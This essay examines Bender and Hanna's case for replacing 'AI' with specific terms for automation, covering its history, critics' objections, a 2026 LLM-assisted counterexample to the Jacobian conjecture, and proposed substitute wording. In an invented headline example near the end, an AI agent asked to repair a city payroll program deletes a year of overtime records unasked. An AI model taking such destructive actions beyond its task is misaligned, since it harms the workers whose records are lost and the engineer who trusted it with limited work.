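# "Don't say AI": Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's case for naming the automation

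## What the norm asks and where it came from

"Artificial intelligence" names a research field that dates from the 1950s. Since the 2010s it has also been the usual commercial label for a wide range of software, from chatbots to facial recognition. Emily M. Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), object to the commercial use. They argue that the label doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies and serves mainly as marketing, and they ask people to name the task the software automates, such as transcription or image classification. "Don't say AI" is loose shorthand for this norm, since Bender and Hanna still say "AI" in several settings.

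Bender, a computational linguist, co-wrote the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper, a much-cited warning about the risks of large language models. Hanna was a senior research scientist on Google's Ethical AI team before moving to DAIR. Since 2022 the two have hosted *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a podcast on which they go through inflated claims about AI and mock them. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) brings the same project to a general audience. They want the public, and decision-makers at every level, to become resistant to hype. The podcast's newsletter gave the publication dates as 13 May in the United States and 22 May in Britain (*The AI Con Book Release*, 2025).

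### The advice and its exemptions

In a single sentence of the first chapter, Bender and Hanna write that conversation gets clearer if one speaks "in terms of 'automation' rather than 'AI'" and looks at precisely what someone is automating. "Automation" is therefore the general word, and a word that describes the specific case is better. They sort the cases into five types. Courts, banks and employers use automatic decision systems to set bail, approve loans and screen résumés. Classification systems sort family photos by who is in them, or match a frame of security footage against a database of driver's licences. Recommender systems order social media feeds and suggest films. A fourth type converts information from one format to another, as in transcription or machine translation. The fifth produces text and images on request, and Bender and Hanna prefer to call these systems "synthetic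 media machines" rather than use the industry's term, "generative AI".

The advice covers anything vendors sell as AI, however it works. According to Bender and Hanna, sellers use the label when they can profit from people believing the product resembles a human. Nobody sells a pocket calculator as AI, though it does arithmetic far better than any person. Bender and Hanna suspect that some products sold as AI are fancy wrappers around spreadsheets.

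Bender and Hanna make an exception to their own rule because a book about such products needs a collective word. They use "AI" as shorthand for technologies sold under that name and tell readers to imagine scare quotes around it every time. Readers can instead substitute something ridiculous, such as "mathy maths" or SALAMI, which stands for "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences".

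Bender later stated the exemptions more exactly with Nanna Inie, an assistant professor at the IT University of Copenhagen. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) advise against using the term "in reference to technologies", but they still use it for the AI industry, because that is the industry's name, and for AI as an ideology. The research field also keeps its name, and Bender (2026) gives it a section, with its conferences and journals, in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*. For the ideology, she draws on the critic Ali Alkhatib, who defines AI as a project to move authority and autonomy away from individuals and towards centralised power. A speaker who follows the norm can thus say that the AI industry is raising money or that a colleague has a doctorate in AI, but would say that a hospital has bought transcription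 software rather than "an AI".

People can follow the norm and still think the software is useful. Bender and Hanna consider spell-checkers worthwhile everyday tools, and they also approve of image processing that helps radiologists decide which parts of a scan need the closest look. Bender made a similar point a month before the book appeared, after the university's newsroom reported that a colleague was "using AI" to improve hearing aids. She thought the work sounded useful, and as far as she could tell, it consisted of statistical modelling of sound input, amplification settings and users' feedback. Bender (2025), in *Calling All Mad Scientists*, asked researchers to describe such work in those terms, above all when they talk to the press.

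### What goes by the name

Much of the present argument is about large language models (LLMs), the component underneath chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. To build one, developers start with an enormous quantity of text and a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. They feed the function a stretch of text, and it computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. They then adjust the numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next, and repeat this across the whole collection. To generate text, the software computes the probabilities for what might follow the user's input, selects one piece, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again.

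After this process, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, for instance on people's ratings of its outputs, which makes the kinds of responses that raters preferred more likely. Finally, they add a chat window, where the user's messages alternate with outputs written in the first person. Companies have also begun to connect LLMs to other software so that the output can book a flight or fill in a calendar, and they sell these combinations as "AI agents".

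Bender and her co-authors coined "stochastic parrots" for LLMs run as text synthesis machines. Bender (2024), repeating the original paper, says these machines combine linguistic forms by probability "without any reference to meaning". Critics accept the mechanical account in the two paragraphs above but dispute the claim about meaning, and that dispute matters a good deal to the case for the norm.

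Besides LLMs, Bender lists systems that calculate the likely shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence or good moves in chess or Go, translation and transcription software, recommenders, and programs that match photographs of the same person. She also includes disreputable software that purports to predict from a photo of someone's face whether that person is a criminal. For transcription, she cites a 1952 paper on the automatic recognition of spoken digits, which predates the term "artificial intelligence" by three years.

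### From Dartmouth to the podcast

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a grant application. On 31 August 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy, with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, asked for money to bring ten men to Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire, for two months the following summer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) based the plan on the conjecture that learning and every other feature of intelligence could, in principle, be described "so precisely" that a machine could simulate them. The new name covered seven topics: the programming of automatic computers, the use of language by machines, networks of artificial neurons, a theory of the size of a calculation, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creative thought.

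Bender argues that the term was marketing from the start. In her account, McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name for a mixed set of problems that would appeal to a funder and set them apart from cybernetics, the study of communication and control made famous by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. McCarthy (1988) confirmed the second motive in a sour review of a book on the field's history, *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, where he recalled that escaping the association with cybernetics was "one of the reasons" for inventing the term. He thought the cyberneticians' concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he didn't want to have to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. He did not give the other reasons, so the appeal to funders (the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500) remains Bender's inference.

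In the same review, McCarthy wrote that the group, as the term "artificial intelligence" suggested, was not considering human behaviour at all, except as a clue to effective ways of doing tasks. He understood the term he had coined in almost the opposite way to Bender and Hanna, who later objected that it invites comparison with people.

Within twenty years, people inside the field were complaining about its vocabulary. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published an essay, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", criticizing his colleagues' habit of giving parts of programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. *Danger of suggestive terminology* quotes a passage in which he calls naming code by its purpose "liberating and enlightening" in ordinary programming. Anyone can check whether a routine named SORT sorts. But a researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has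 assumed what needs to be shown, and may mislead many people, himself first of all. McDermott proposed naming the loop G0034 instead, then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 implements some part of understanding. He called names like UNDERSTAND "wishful mnemonics". *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts how the phrase came back into use when the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell made it one of the fallacies in her paper "Why AI is Harder Than We Think".

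Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, quote McDermott as a forerunner, which he is, though his rule is less strict than theirs. He treats the researcher as guilty "until proven innocent", so someone could one day justify the name UNDERSTAND. Bender and Inie write that even the most flawless performance of a task that people associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. McDermott was also concerned with the names specialists gave to parts of their programs. He did not ask anyone to give up the name of the field's products, which were few in 1976.

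AI was out of fashion for long stretches after that, and Bender and Hanna point out that companies building speech synthesis, machine translation and robotics during those periods did not call them AI. The label returned in the 2010s, when cheap chips and abundant web data made deep learning practical. Deep learning involves training large artificial neural networks to pick up patterns in data.

The Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law was the first institution in this lineage to drop the term. In March 2022 its executive director, Emily Tucker, announced that staff would immediately stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in their work on the harms of digital technology. In *Artifice and Intelligence*, Tucker (2022) began with Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting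 to be contradicted. She feared that this had come true, through marketing more than through any advance in computing of the kind Turing had in mind.

Tucker gave her staff four guidelines. The first, which is close to what Bender and Hanna would later recommend, is to be as specific as possible about what the technology is and how it works. Instead of "Face recognition uses artificial intelligence", a writer would say that tech companies use massive data sets to train algorithms to match images of faces. The second is to admit what the writer cannot find out, and why. If an employer's emotion-detection software is a trade secret, the writer should say so. The third is to name the company. In Tucker's example, instead of writing that "states use AI" to verify the identities of people claiming unemployment benefits, a writer would say that states contract with ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching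 algorithm Rekognition. The fourth is to assign agency to the people who build and use a system, never to the system itself, so "machine learning" might become "machine training".

Bender and Hanna are more relaxed about that last term, and use "machine learning" to mean statistical methods that extract patterns from data. Tucker presented the change as a creative practice that might support intellectual discipline, not as a "statement of creed" or an attempt to create new taboos. She admitted that people at the centre did not yet know how it would affect their thinking.

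The podcast began that same spring as a suggestion in a group chat. As Bender and Hanna tell it, they were discussing with the researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell how to answer pieces of hype that were too long to address in a thread of tweets. Mitchell suggested doing it in the style of *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television show whose characters talk over bad science-fiction films. Some months later Bender came across "Can Machines Learn How to Behave?", a post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google with an estimated reading time of an hour. She and Hanna went through it on a livestream, which they expected to take one session but took three, and then they kept going. Much of the book's tone, including its joke names for AI, comes from the podcast.

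### The norm in 2026

In 2026 Bender restated the case in an encyclopedia article and a set of working instructions. The article appeared online on 25 June in the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Science, Technology, and Society*. In it, she declines to define artificial intelligence, saying that people keep reappropriating the term to mean different things, and she warns that any discussion of it without a working definition risks incoherence. She instead describes seven uses of the idea: as a research field, an ideology, an approach to cognitive science, a parlour trick, a way of hiding human labour, a way of shifting accountability, and a way of centralising power.

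The instructions came out the same day in the podcast's newsletter. They build on a line of research that began with *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, including Bender, 2024), which sorted the human-like wording in descriptions of software into categories and tested how it affected readers' trust. The book's advice concerned only the noun "AI", but Bender and Inie extend it to all anthropomorphizing language, including verbs. They would object to the statement that ChatGPT "struggles" with arithmetic, even on a page that never uses the term "AI". They would also have people say what a chatbot is good *for*, since "good at" implies that it has skills.

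They also recommend a fixed replacement for "AI", which the book did not, suggesting "probabilistic automation" when a writer cannot name the specific system. They say their term fits many, but not all, of the things that companies sell as AI.

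## Why they say the label misleads, and what critics answer

Bender and Hanna object to the term "AI" itself, not just to how companies market it, because of its effect on an audience. They hold that it makes separate systems look like one, lends the appeal of chatbots to unrelated products, depends on a muddled idea of intelligence, and hides workers and decision-makers. Each claim could be true without the others, and the evidence for some is stronger than for the rest.

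### One word for separate systems

A program that predicts the shape of a protein can't translate a letter, and translation software can't play chess. Bender argues that buyers who hear a single word for all such programs will picture a single technology behind them, and that a technology that did so many unrelated things would seem able to learn as flexibly as a person. In her encyclopedia article, she calls this an illusion, writing that "these are all separate systems" and that, even where some share components, "they are all purpose-built". She told the technology news site GeekWire in 2025 that nobody would ever hear her say there were good things about AI, because "I don't think AI is a thing". She would judge particular kinds of automation case by case.

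Nicholas Vincent, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University in Canada, makes similar distinctions in the university's *‘Glosslighting’ the public* (2026). He points out that a search engine, a chatbot, a film recommendation and the model that detects stop signs for a self-driving car are all different. Bender's description is right for products like these, since a face-matching system, for example, only compares faces.

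General-purpose models are different. People use Anthropic's Claude models to answer questions, translate documents and write software, and in July 2026 a mathematician used one to settle a famous problem, the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture, which took its modern form in 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or squashes space around each point. Where it isn't zero, the map doesn't fold space, so someone who knows roughly where the input was can recover it from the output. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a second polynomial map can always recover the input from the output alone.

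It won't. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted this map on X:

F(x, y, z) = ((1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 at every point. Yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all produce the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), so that output can't be traced back to a single input. Alpöge found the map with Claude Fable 5, a large language model rather than a specialized algebra program, Monash Lens reported in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (2026). He says Fable did the work during the World Cup final. Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had helped solve an 80-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026).

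Within a day of Alpöge's post, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, had checked the map in Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. They proved that the determinant is constant, that the map sends the three inputs to the same output, and that similar maps exist in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case remains open.

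Bender could defend the word "purpose-built" by drawing on her distinction between several senses of "general". In one sense, an algorithm can be general-purpose even though any given system is specialised for the task it was trained on. An LLM could then be said to have a single task, continuing text, which includes translation, programming and algebra because they all come as text. But this defence undermines the reason for using the word, which was that the label gives a false impression of one thing doing many jobs, because a single LLM still does all of these jobs.

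A narrower version of the argument still holds. Fable's success in algebra is no evidence about the risk-scoring software that a court is thinking of buying, but a judge who hears both called "AI" may think it is. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that what is true of one system called "AI" may not be true of another. They also argue that protesters who attack "AI" as a single menace help to promote the idea of a powerful, autonomous thing, which is what the companies want people to believe in. Bender is open to the same criticism. On 28 August 2026, after the summer's results in mathematics, Bender (2026) announced a newsletter piece on leaving an "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for firm "AI" resistance. She would presumably answer that she is resisting an industry and an ideology, both of which she still calls "AI".

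### Synthetic text and a checked proof

In Bender and Hanna's vocabulary, the map is "synthetic text" rather than the work of "AI". The term fairly describes how the formula came about, since software generated a string of symbols that no person had composed, but it doesn't indicate whether the string is correct. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a post on the consultant John D. Cook's blog, describes a question put to Claude in the same week about what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample turned up. Claude replied that no counterexample had been found and the problem was still open. "Synthetic text" applies equally to that false reply and to the map, which is a theorem.

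The term works well as a warning about the denial, which was fluent, confident and out of date. It is less useful for the map, because anyone patient enough can check it by multiplying out the brackets, without having to trust the source.

Bender has made stronger claims than "synthetic text", and they have not held up well. In 2023 she told TIME that anyone who thought a machine-learning system could pick up things absent from its training data was "expecting magic". In a lecture the following year, according to a 2026 review of *The AI Con* in The Philosophical Salon, she said that an LLM's output is correct only by chance and that one might as well consult a Magic 8 Ball. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was not in the training data, because nobody had found it yet. Chance is also a poor explanation for it. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture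 counterexample* (2026), notes that a map of this degree would ordinarily have a determinant with more than a thousand varying terms, all of which have to cancel. A general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so he thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map.

None of this proves that Fable understands algebra. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, complained that the result gave the "how" without the "why", and it was people who later worked out a geometric explanation. In Tao's version, one multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three inputs give the same output. Bender can still hold that LLMs handle only the form of language, but it doesn't follow that they are right only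 by luck.

Reviewers had challenged Bender and Hanna about what the technology can do before the counterexample appeared. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, in *"The AI Con" Con*, thinks the book's account of the technology would have been accurate enough in 2020 but is now out of date. He objects that Bender and Hanna look only at text prediction and ignore what models gain from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful outputs. They finished writing in September 2024, so they could not have known about the results of 2026. The encyclopedia article is harder to excuse, because it appeared less than a month before Alpöge's post and still describes talk of general-purpose systems as a marketing pitch.

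The reviewer in The Philosophical Salon, who admires the chapters on labour and public services, argues that Bender and Hanna contradict themselves. They write that what companies are developing as AI "does not work", but they also document translators, illustrators and editors who have lost work to it. He argues that if users regularly select, discard and correct the output, its usefulness is an empirical fact. He overstates the contradiction, since an employer may knowingly accept worse work because it's cheaper, and Hanna predicted to GeekWire that AI won't take people's jobs but will make them "shittier". But "does not work" is a poor way to express that, because readers can test the claim and will often find that LLMs now do work.

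Bender came closest to a reply in an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* in late 2025. She accepted automatic transcription, partly because a journalist with the recording can check the transcript. She saw no reasonable uses for chatbots like ChatGPT, citing their labour and environmental costs. She also argued that people who ask a chatbot a medical question lose the chance to see whether the answer came from the Mayo Clinic, a television doctor or a forum of fellow patients. These objections would apply however capable the software became. They also concern particular products, and someone could make all of them while calling the products AI. As for her point about checking, a mathematician is better able to check Alpöge's formula than a journalist is to check a transcript.

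### Credibility borrowed from chatbots

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations using a few simple rules. It swapped "I" and "you" and added stock phrases, so "You hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you?" The word "everybody" could trigger "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Weizenbaum made the program imitate the kind of psychotherapist who repeats patients' statements back to them as questions, so it needed almost no information about the world.

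Weizenbaum expected that people who saw ELIZA's rules would realise the program understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, and psychologists talked of offering computer therapy more widely. The tendency to credit a fluent program with understanding is now called the ELIZA effect. Bender attributes it to how people ordinarily interpret language. Listeners ask what this person, with these beliefs and this audience, must have meant by choosing these words, rather than simply decoding the words themselves. To do this, they have to imagine a mind behind the text. They do so by reflex, even when there isn't one, and a chat window full of first-person sentences encourages the habit.

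Bender goes on to argue that because chatbots share a label with other software, salespeople can use the impression chatbots make to sell products that don't involve language at all. Someone who has had an uncannily good conversation with ChatGPT may be more willing to believe that another system can identify criminals from photographs, because both are called "AI".

This mechanism is plausible, and Luccioni and LaCroix partly support it with their observation that the public and the financial markets now largely equate AI with LLMs and chatbots. But Bender's evidence for the transfer is thin. She reports global AI investment of $252.3 billion in 2024 and says that what she calls the parlour trick has been effective at attracting venture capital. Investment could be similarly high if investors simply liked chatbots. Isolating the label's effect would require describing one product in two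 ways and comparing reactions, which is what experiments on wording attempt.

Critics also deny that the impression chatbots make is simply a mistake. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if learning which words go together rules out intelligence, then learning through associations between neurons should rule it out in people too. The journalist Robert Wright asked Bender how she could know that AI systems aren't conscious when nobody can be certain even about other people. According to *"The AI Con" Con*, she answered that she doesn't converse with people who won't posit her humanity as an axiom. She and Hanna regard comparing people to AI systems as part of the harm. Bender told KQED that once a boss thinks of people as systems for outputting words, it's a small step to valuing workers by how many words they put out. That is a reason to be careful with the comparison, but it doesn't answer Wright's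 question.

ELIZA shows that fluent conversation is weak evidence of understanding, but it has no bearing on other kinds of evidence, such as a program that compiles or a determinant that comes out constant.

### "Intelligence" and its double meanings

Bender objects to the word "intelligence" partly because of its history, calling it an ill-defined concept rooted in race science and in the idea that one number can represent a person's cognitive abilities. She says definitions of AI based on it end in vague comparisons with people. One such definition might count software as AI if it does something that only people could do before, but then software would stop being AI as soon as people got used to it. Another might require software to be able to do anything a person can, and none of the products now on sale would qualify.

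*"The AI Con" Con* answers that a word can refer to something real without having a precise definition. "Explosion" is hard to define precisely, but things still explode. Philosophers have no agreed definition of knowledge, but people still know things. A defendant can't escape a murder charge by pointing to disputes over the meaning of "murder". The reviewer's own definition of AI, a computer that performs cognitive tasks similar to those of humans, is loose enough to include a pocket calculator, but he is right that a word doesn't need a precise definition to refer to something.

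Luccioni and LaCroix, who share much of Bender's outlook, distinguish three problems that she tends to treat as one. People use "AI" for methods, models, products and imagined future machines, often without noticing the switch. They have no agreed test for what qualifies. And the things they count as AI may have no common nature. Luccioni and LaCroix say that none of these problems logically entails the others. Bender has good evidence for all three, but they don't show that "AI" refers to nothing. People understand the word "medicine" even though it covers aspirin and vaccines, which work in quite different ways.

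Showing that McCarthy and his colleagues chose the term to win a grant doesn't help either. "Robot" comes from a 1920 play about artificial biological workers, and today it refers to welding arms in car factories. A word's origin may explain its overtones, but what it refers to now depends on how people use it. The history of a rival name supports the same point. Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) recalls that in 1956 the researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon preferred "complex information processing", and quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi's view that this name would have left "many fewer myths to contend with". He may well be right, but Newell and Simon admitted that even under their duller name the language "must still remain vague".

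The label's overtones are the better target, and LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) strongly support Bender and Hanna on this point in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. Polysemy, where a word has several related meanings, is ordinary. They call it strategic when a speaker benefits from invoking two of those meanings at once. They coin "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a technically redefined word to evoke its familiar meaning while keeping the option of falling back on the technical one.

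"Agent" is one of their examples. In everyday use, an agent deliberates and acts, and may be to blame. Technically, an AI agent is a loop: software generates text, extracts instructions from it, calls other programs, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Google's description of its agents mentions reasoning, planning and "a level of autonomy". "Reasoning" is a similar case. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" introduced a technique that gets a model to produce intermediate steps before an answer. Despite its title, the paper left open whether the network was actually reasoning.

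LaCroix and colleagues say glosslighting can happen without anyone lying, because different audiences hear different things and institutions reward the exciting version. Vincent, who borrows the term, goes further and calls the language of AI "intentionally confusing", which is harder to establish. LaCroix and colleagues are more cautious than Bender about the phrase "artificial intelligence" itself. They agree that AI as advertised doesn't exist, but deny that the phrase simply refers to nothing, as "the present King of France" does.

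Making Science Public's *AI literacy and the case for polysemy awareness* (2026) observes that critical writing on AI also depends on terms such as "understanding" and "bias", which have many meanings and do much to advance ideological positions. "AI is not a thing" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that the label covers a mix of different things, which is true and fairly mild, or that there is nothing there to worry about. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) accuses the political left of something close to the second reading. He describes a movement that has talked itself into hating, mocking and ignoring the technology all at once, and cites as an example the magazine *N+1*, which called the term "intelligence" the generative AI sector's greatest marketing feat.

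### Workers and decision-makers out of view

Bender says companies gain when customers credit a product's performance to clever software or engineers, though other people do much of the work. She cites an estimate by the research firm Cognilytica that about 80 per cent of the effort behind a machine-learning product is data work, such as collecting and labelling examples, which is often done by people who earn very little. Other workers rate a model's outputs or run services that customers believe are automatic. Her examples include Amazon's "Just Walk Out" system, which let shoppers leave a store without queuing to pay. In 2024 *Business Insider* reported that the system relied on hundreds of workers in India who watched people shop.

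Bender and Hanna's slogan for this is "AI is always people". Bentham's Bulldog replies that their evidence, human oversight of some self-driving cars, shows at most that AI is "SOMETIMES people". He understates their evidence, since people also wrote the training text and labelled the images. But the slogan shifts between two claims. One is that human labour went into the product, which is as true of shirts as it is of AI. The other is that hidden workers are operating the product right now, which is a scandal where it happens but isn't true of all AI.

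The word "AI" matters here mostly because of the sentences it appears in. Bender's example for KQED was "AI needs lots and lots of data". The accurate version is that people who want to build a system are amassing data. The same correction applies to good news. *the tool is not the author*, a blog post about the Jacobian result, criticizes press coverage for focusing on the LLM and sidelining Alpöge, a highly trained number theorist. Bender and Hanna would surely agree. Alpöge might not fully agree with them, since his announcement thanked Mathew for asking about the problem and his "other close friend fable" for working on it.

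In the same way, a sentence can leave out who is responsible. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, a chatbot built to help citizens use government services, would become a cabinet minister and decide public tenders. The stated aim was to prevent corruption. Bender argues that a program can award contracts if the task is purely mechanical. But if it takes judgement, which she thinks far more likely, she says elected officials are shirking a duty and replacing it with a lottery at best, and more probably a repetition of old biases.

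She doesn't consider a middle course, in which software scores bids against published criteria and a named official signs the award and takes responsibility for it. It is also doubtful how much the label contributes. Bender herself relies on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed four ways in which computers obscure accountability: many people have a hand in a system, licences disclaim liability, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and people can blame the computer. All four would apply to a tender-scoring program that nobody had ever called AI. But such a program could hardly have been given a seat in the cabinet. For that, Rama needed a public willing to entertain the idea of software as a colleague, and a chatbot with a woman's name and the label "AI" suited that purpose better than ordinary scoring software.

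## How to replace the word, and where replacement fails

A writer who accepts the case against "AI" needs a replacement. In their June 2026 guide, Bender and Inie describe finding one as a habit that takes work to form. Writers notice a word that makes software sound human, find an alternative and keep using it until it comes naturally. Bender and Inie want substitutes that readers can understand without an explanation. They admit that some of their suggestions are clunky and longer than the originals, but they think it does no harm to stop and consider what the software does.

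### From the noun to the sentence

Finding a replacement for "AI" is the hard part, because the writer must first know what the system does. In October 2023 Bender gave a committee of the US House of Representatives a list of helpful questions about what is being automated, who is automating it and why, who benefits, and how well the automation works in the case at hand. According to a review in Scroll.in, the book also includes questions about whom the technology harms and what recourse they have. Writers also need to check that a product is automated before calling it "automation". Bender told Gulan Media (2026) that a product sold as AI "might be automation", since some such products turn out to be people working behind the scenes.

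The writer then describes what people use the system to do, often adding what goes in and what comes out, as in "software that turns recordings of meetings into text". Where possible, the writer also makes a person the subject of the verb, so "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT". Where no person fits, the writer chooses a verb that implies less intention, so software "displays" a solution instead of "revealing" it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates Melanie Mitchell's advice with a similar change, from saying that an AI system "knows" the answer to saying that its output contains the answer. That change keeps the term "AI", so a writer can adopt the verbs without the rest of the norm.

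Bender and Inie sort the wording they object to by the human quality it attributes to a machine. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing “AI”*, lists the eight categories in the research paper behind the guide. Two concern thinking and its products, such as "recognition" and "skills". The others are emotion, communication, agency, comparisons with human jobs such as "tutor", names and pronouns, and biological metaphors. The guide offers no replacements for emotional wording because Bender and Inie say computers have no emotional states to describe. A writer who says they "coaxed" a program into an answer therefore has to rewrite the whole sentence.

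| Usual wording | Replacement | Category |
|---|---|---|
| artificial intelligence | probabilistic automation | thinking |
| speech recognition | automatic transcription | thinking |
| hallucination | undesirable output | thinking |
| the model shows bias | the model reflects bias | thinking |
| prompt | text input | communication |
| chatbot | conversation simulator | communication |
| AI agent | probabilistic, unverified software manipulator | agency |
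| the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights | biological metaphor |

These replacements vary in quality. "Automatic transcription" names the machine's output, which "speech recognition" doesn't, but it doesn't fit a lamp that switches on at a spoken command. "Undesirable output" is vaguer than "hallucination", the word it replaces, because it covers insults and unwanted computer code as well as false statements. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary on policy language, argues that "hallucination" already covers too many different problems, such as missing source material, unclear prompts and manipulated training data. Bender and Inie had already argued that the same process produces good and bad outputs, and that only the people reading them can tell the difference. But those people still need to know what went wrong,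 and "the chatbot's output cited a court case that doesn't exist" would tell them.

The last replacement in the table removes the eating metaphor, but also any mention of people. By Bender and Inie's own advice on agency, it should name developers as the ones who use data to set the model's weights.

### Two invented headlines

Suppose a local paper prints "Hospital uses AI to cut waiting times". To replace "AI", the reporter has to ask the hospital what the software does. Perhaps doctors use it to transcribe recordings of consultations, which leaves them time for more patients. Or perhaps nurses in the emergency department use it to score how urgently patients need treatment, based on their symptoms. The headline could then be "Doctors save time with automatic transcription" or "Hospital ranks emergency patients by computer score".

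The two rewrites prompt different questions. Readers of the transcription story may want to know whether doctors check the text and who keeps the recordings. Readers of the scoring story will ask who tested the scores and whether a nurse can overrule one. The original headline prompted neither set of questions because it could have meant either product.

It could also have meant something worse. *AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes software that predicts how long patients covered by Medicare, the American insurance scheme for people over 65, will need to stay in care. In one case it estimated that an 85-year-old woman would be ready to leave in seventeen days. After seventeen days she was in severe pain and couldn't push a walker without help, but her insurance payments stopped anyway.

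The rewrite takes a phone call and a few words, but it can also introduce an error. If the hospital's product also drafts a summary of each consultation, "transcription" leaves out the step where an LLM may add something nobody said, while the vaguer "AI" at least doesn't rule it out. If the hospital won't say what its software does, the reporter can follow Tucker's rule and report that it won't.

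The second headline is "AI agent repairs city's payroll program overnight". The product reads files, writes code and runs it. Its input is an engineer's request and the city's files, and its output is a changed program. In between, text from the LLM determines which file the product opens next, which command it runs and whether it tries again after a failed test. "Code repair" describes what the product did that night, but the same product could have sorted invoices instead.

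Putting a person first gives "City engineer repairs payroll program with software that writes and runs code". This is better in one way, because readers learn that a city employee let software run its own code on the payroll system, whereas "AI agent" makes the arrangement sound like hiring someone.

But suppose the software also deleted a year of overtime records while the engineer was asleep. "Engineer deletes overtime records" would be unfair to her, since she only asked for a repair and didn't know the records would be deleted. "Software deletes overtime records after engineer requests repair" is better, and it isn't anthropomorphic, since programs delete files all the time. Bender and Inie would still want to know who gave the software permission to alter the records, and a full account would include that along with the request and the deletion. A rule that always made a person the subject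 would leave out the fact that no person chose to delete the records.

The old technical meaning of "agent" does express this. As Brookings explains, early AI researchers used the word for a system that selects actions in an environment to optimise some measure of performance. The word suggests much more in ordinary English, but Bender and Inie offer no neutral replacement for its technical meaning.

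### General terms and loaded ones

The payroll example is awkward because the product has no single function, and the same is true of any general-purpose model. Bender and Inie advise naming the product or what it does. This works well for "The clerk used Claude to translate a letter", because the clerk has already chosen a use. It is harder to name a function when a council is buying ten thousand licences or a regulator is deciding what tests a model must pass before release, because neither has chosen a use. The product's name may not help much either. Bender and Inie concede that when a company gives its software a person's name, as Anthropic did with Claude, everyone else must repeat it or use a phrase like "Anthropic's conversation simulator", which also poorly describes a product used mostly to edit code.

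In a short blog post, *AI is not AI is not AI*, Dahlgren accepts that more specific words are useful but finds long descriptions annoying in everyday conversation. Dahlgren adds that many systems belong to several categories, and that people need some generic term. Bender needs one too, and still uses "AI" in scare quotes in her 2026 University of Washington lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*.

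"General-purpose model" would often work as a replacement. It doesn't imply intelligence, and a buyer can infer from it that nobody designed the product for their particular job. Bender is unlikely to adopt it, since she regards talk of general-purpose systems as part of the sales pitch.

Bender and Inie's own fallback term, "probabilistic automation", has gaps that they acknowledge. It doesn't fit programs that follow hand-written rules, such as ELIZA, or services that hidden workers perform, yet it covers plenty of software that hardly anyone calls AI, such as an insurer's premium calculator. Some readers may also take "probabilistic" to mean erratic, when it refers to the use of statistical patterns. A face-matching program can use such patterns and still give the same score every time it compares the same two photographs.

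The bigger problem is that "probabilistic automation" is also an umbrella term. Removing "intelligence" helps if that word misleads people, but the new term still groups chatbots with protein prediction, which was Bender's first complaint about "AI". "Probabilistic automation will transform medicine" is no clearer than "AI will transform medicine" about what will happen to patients.

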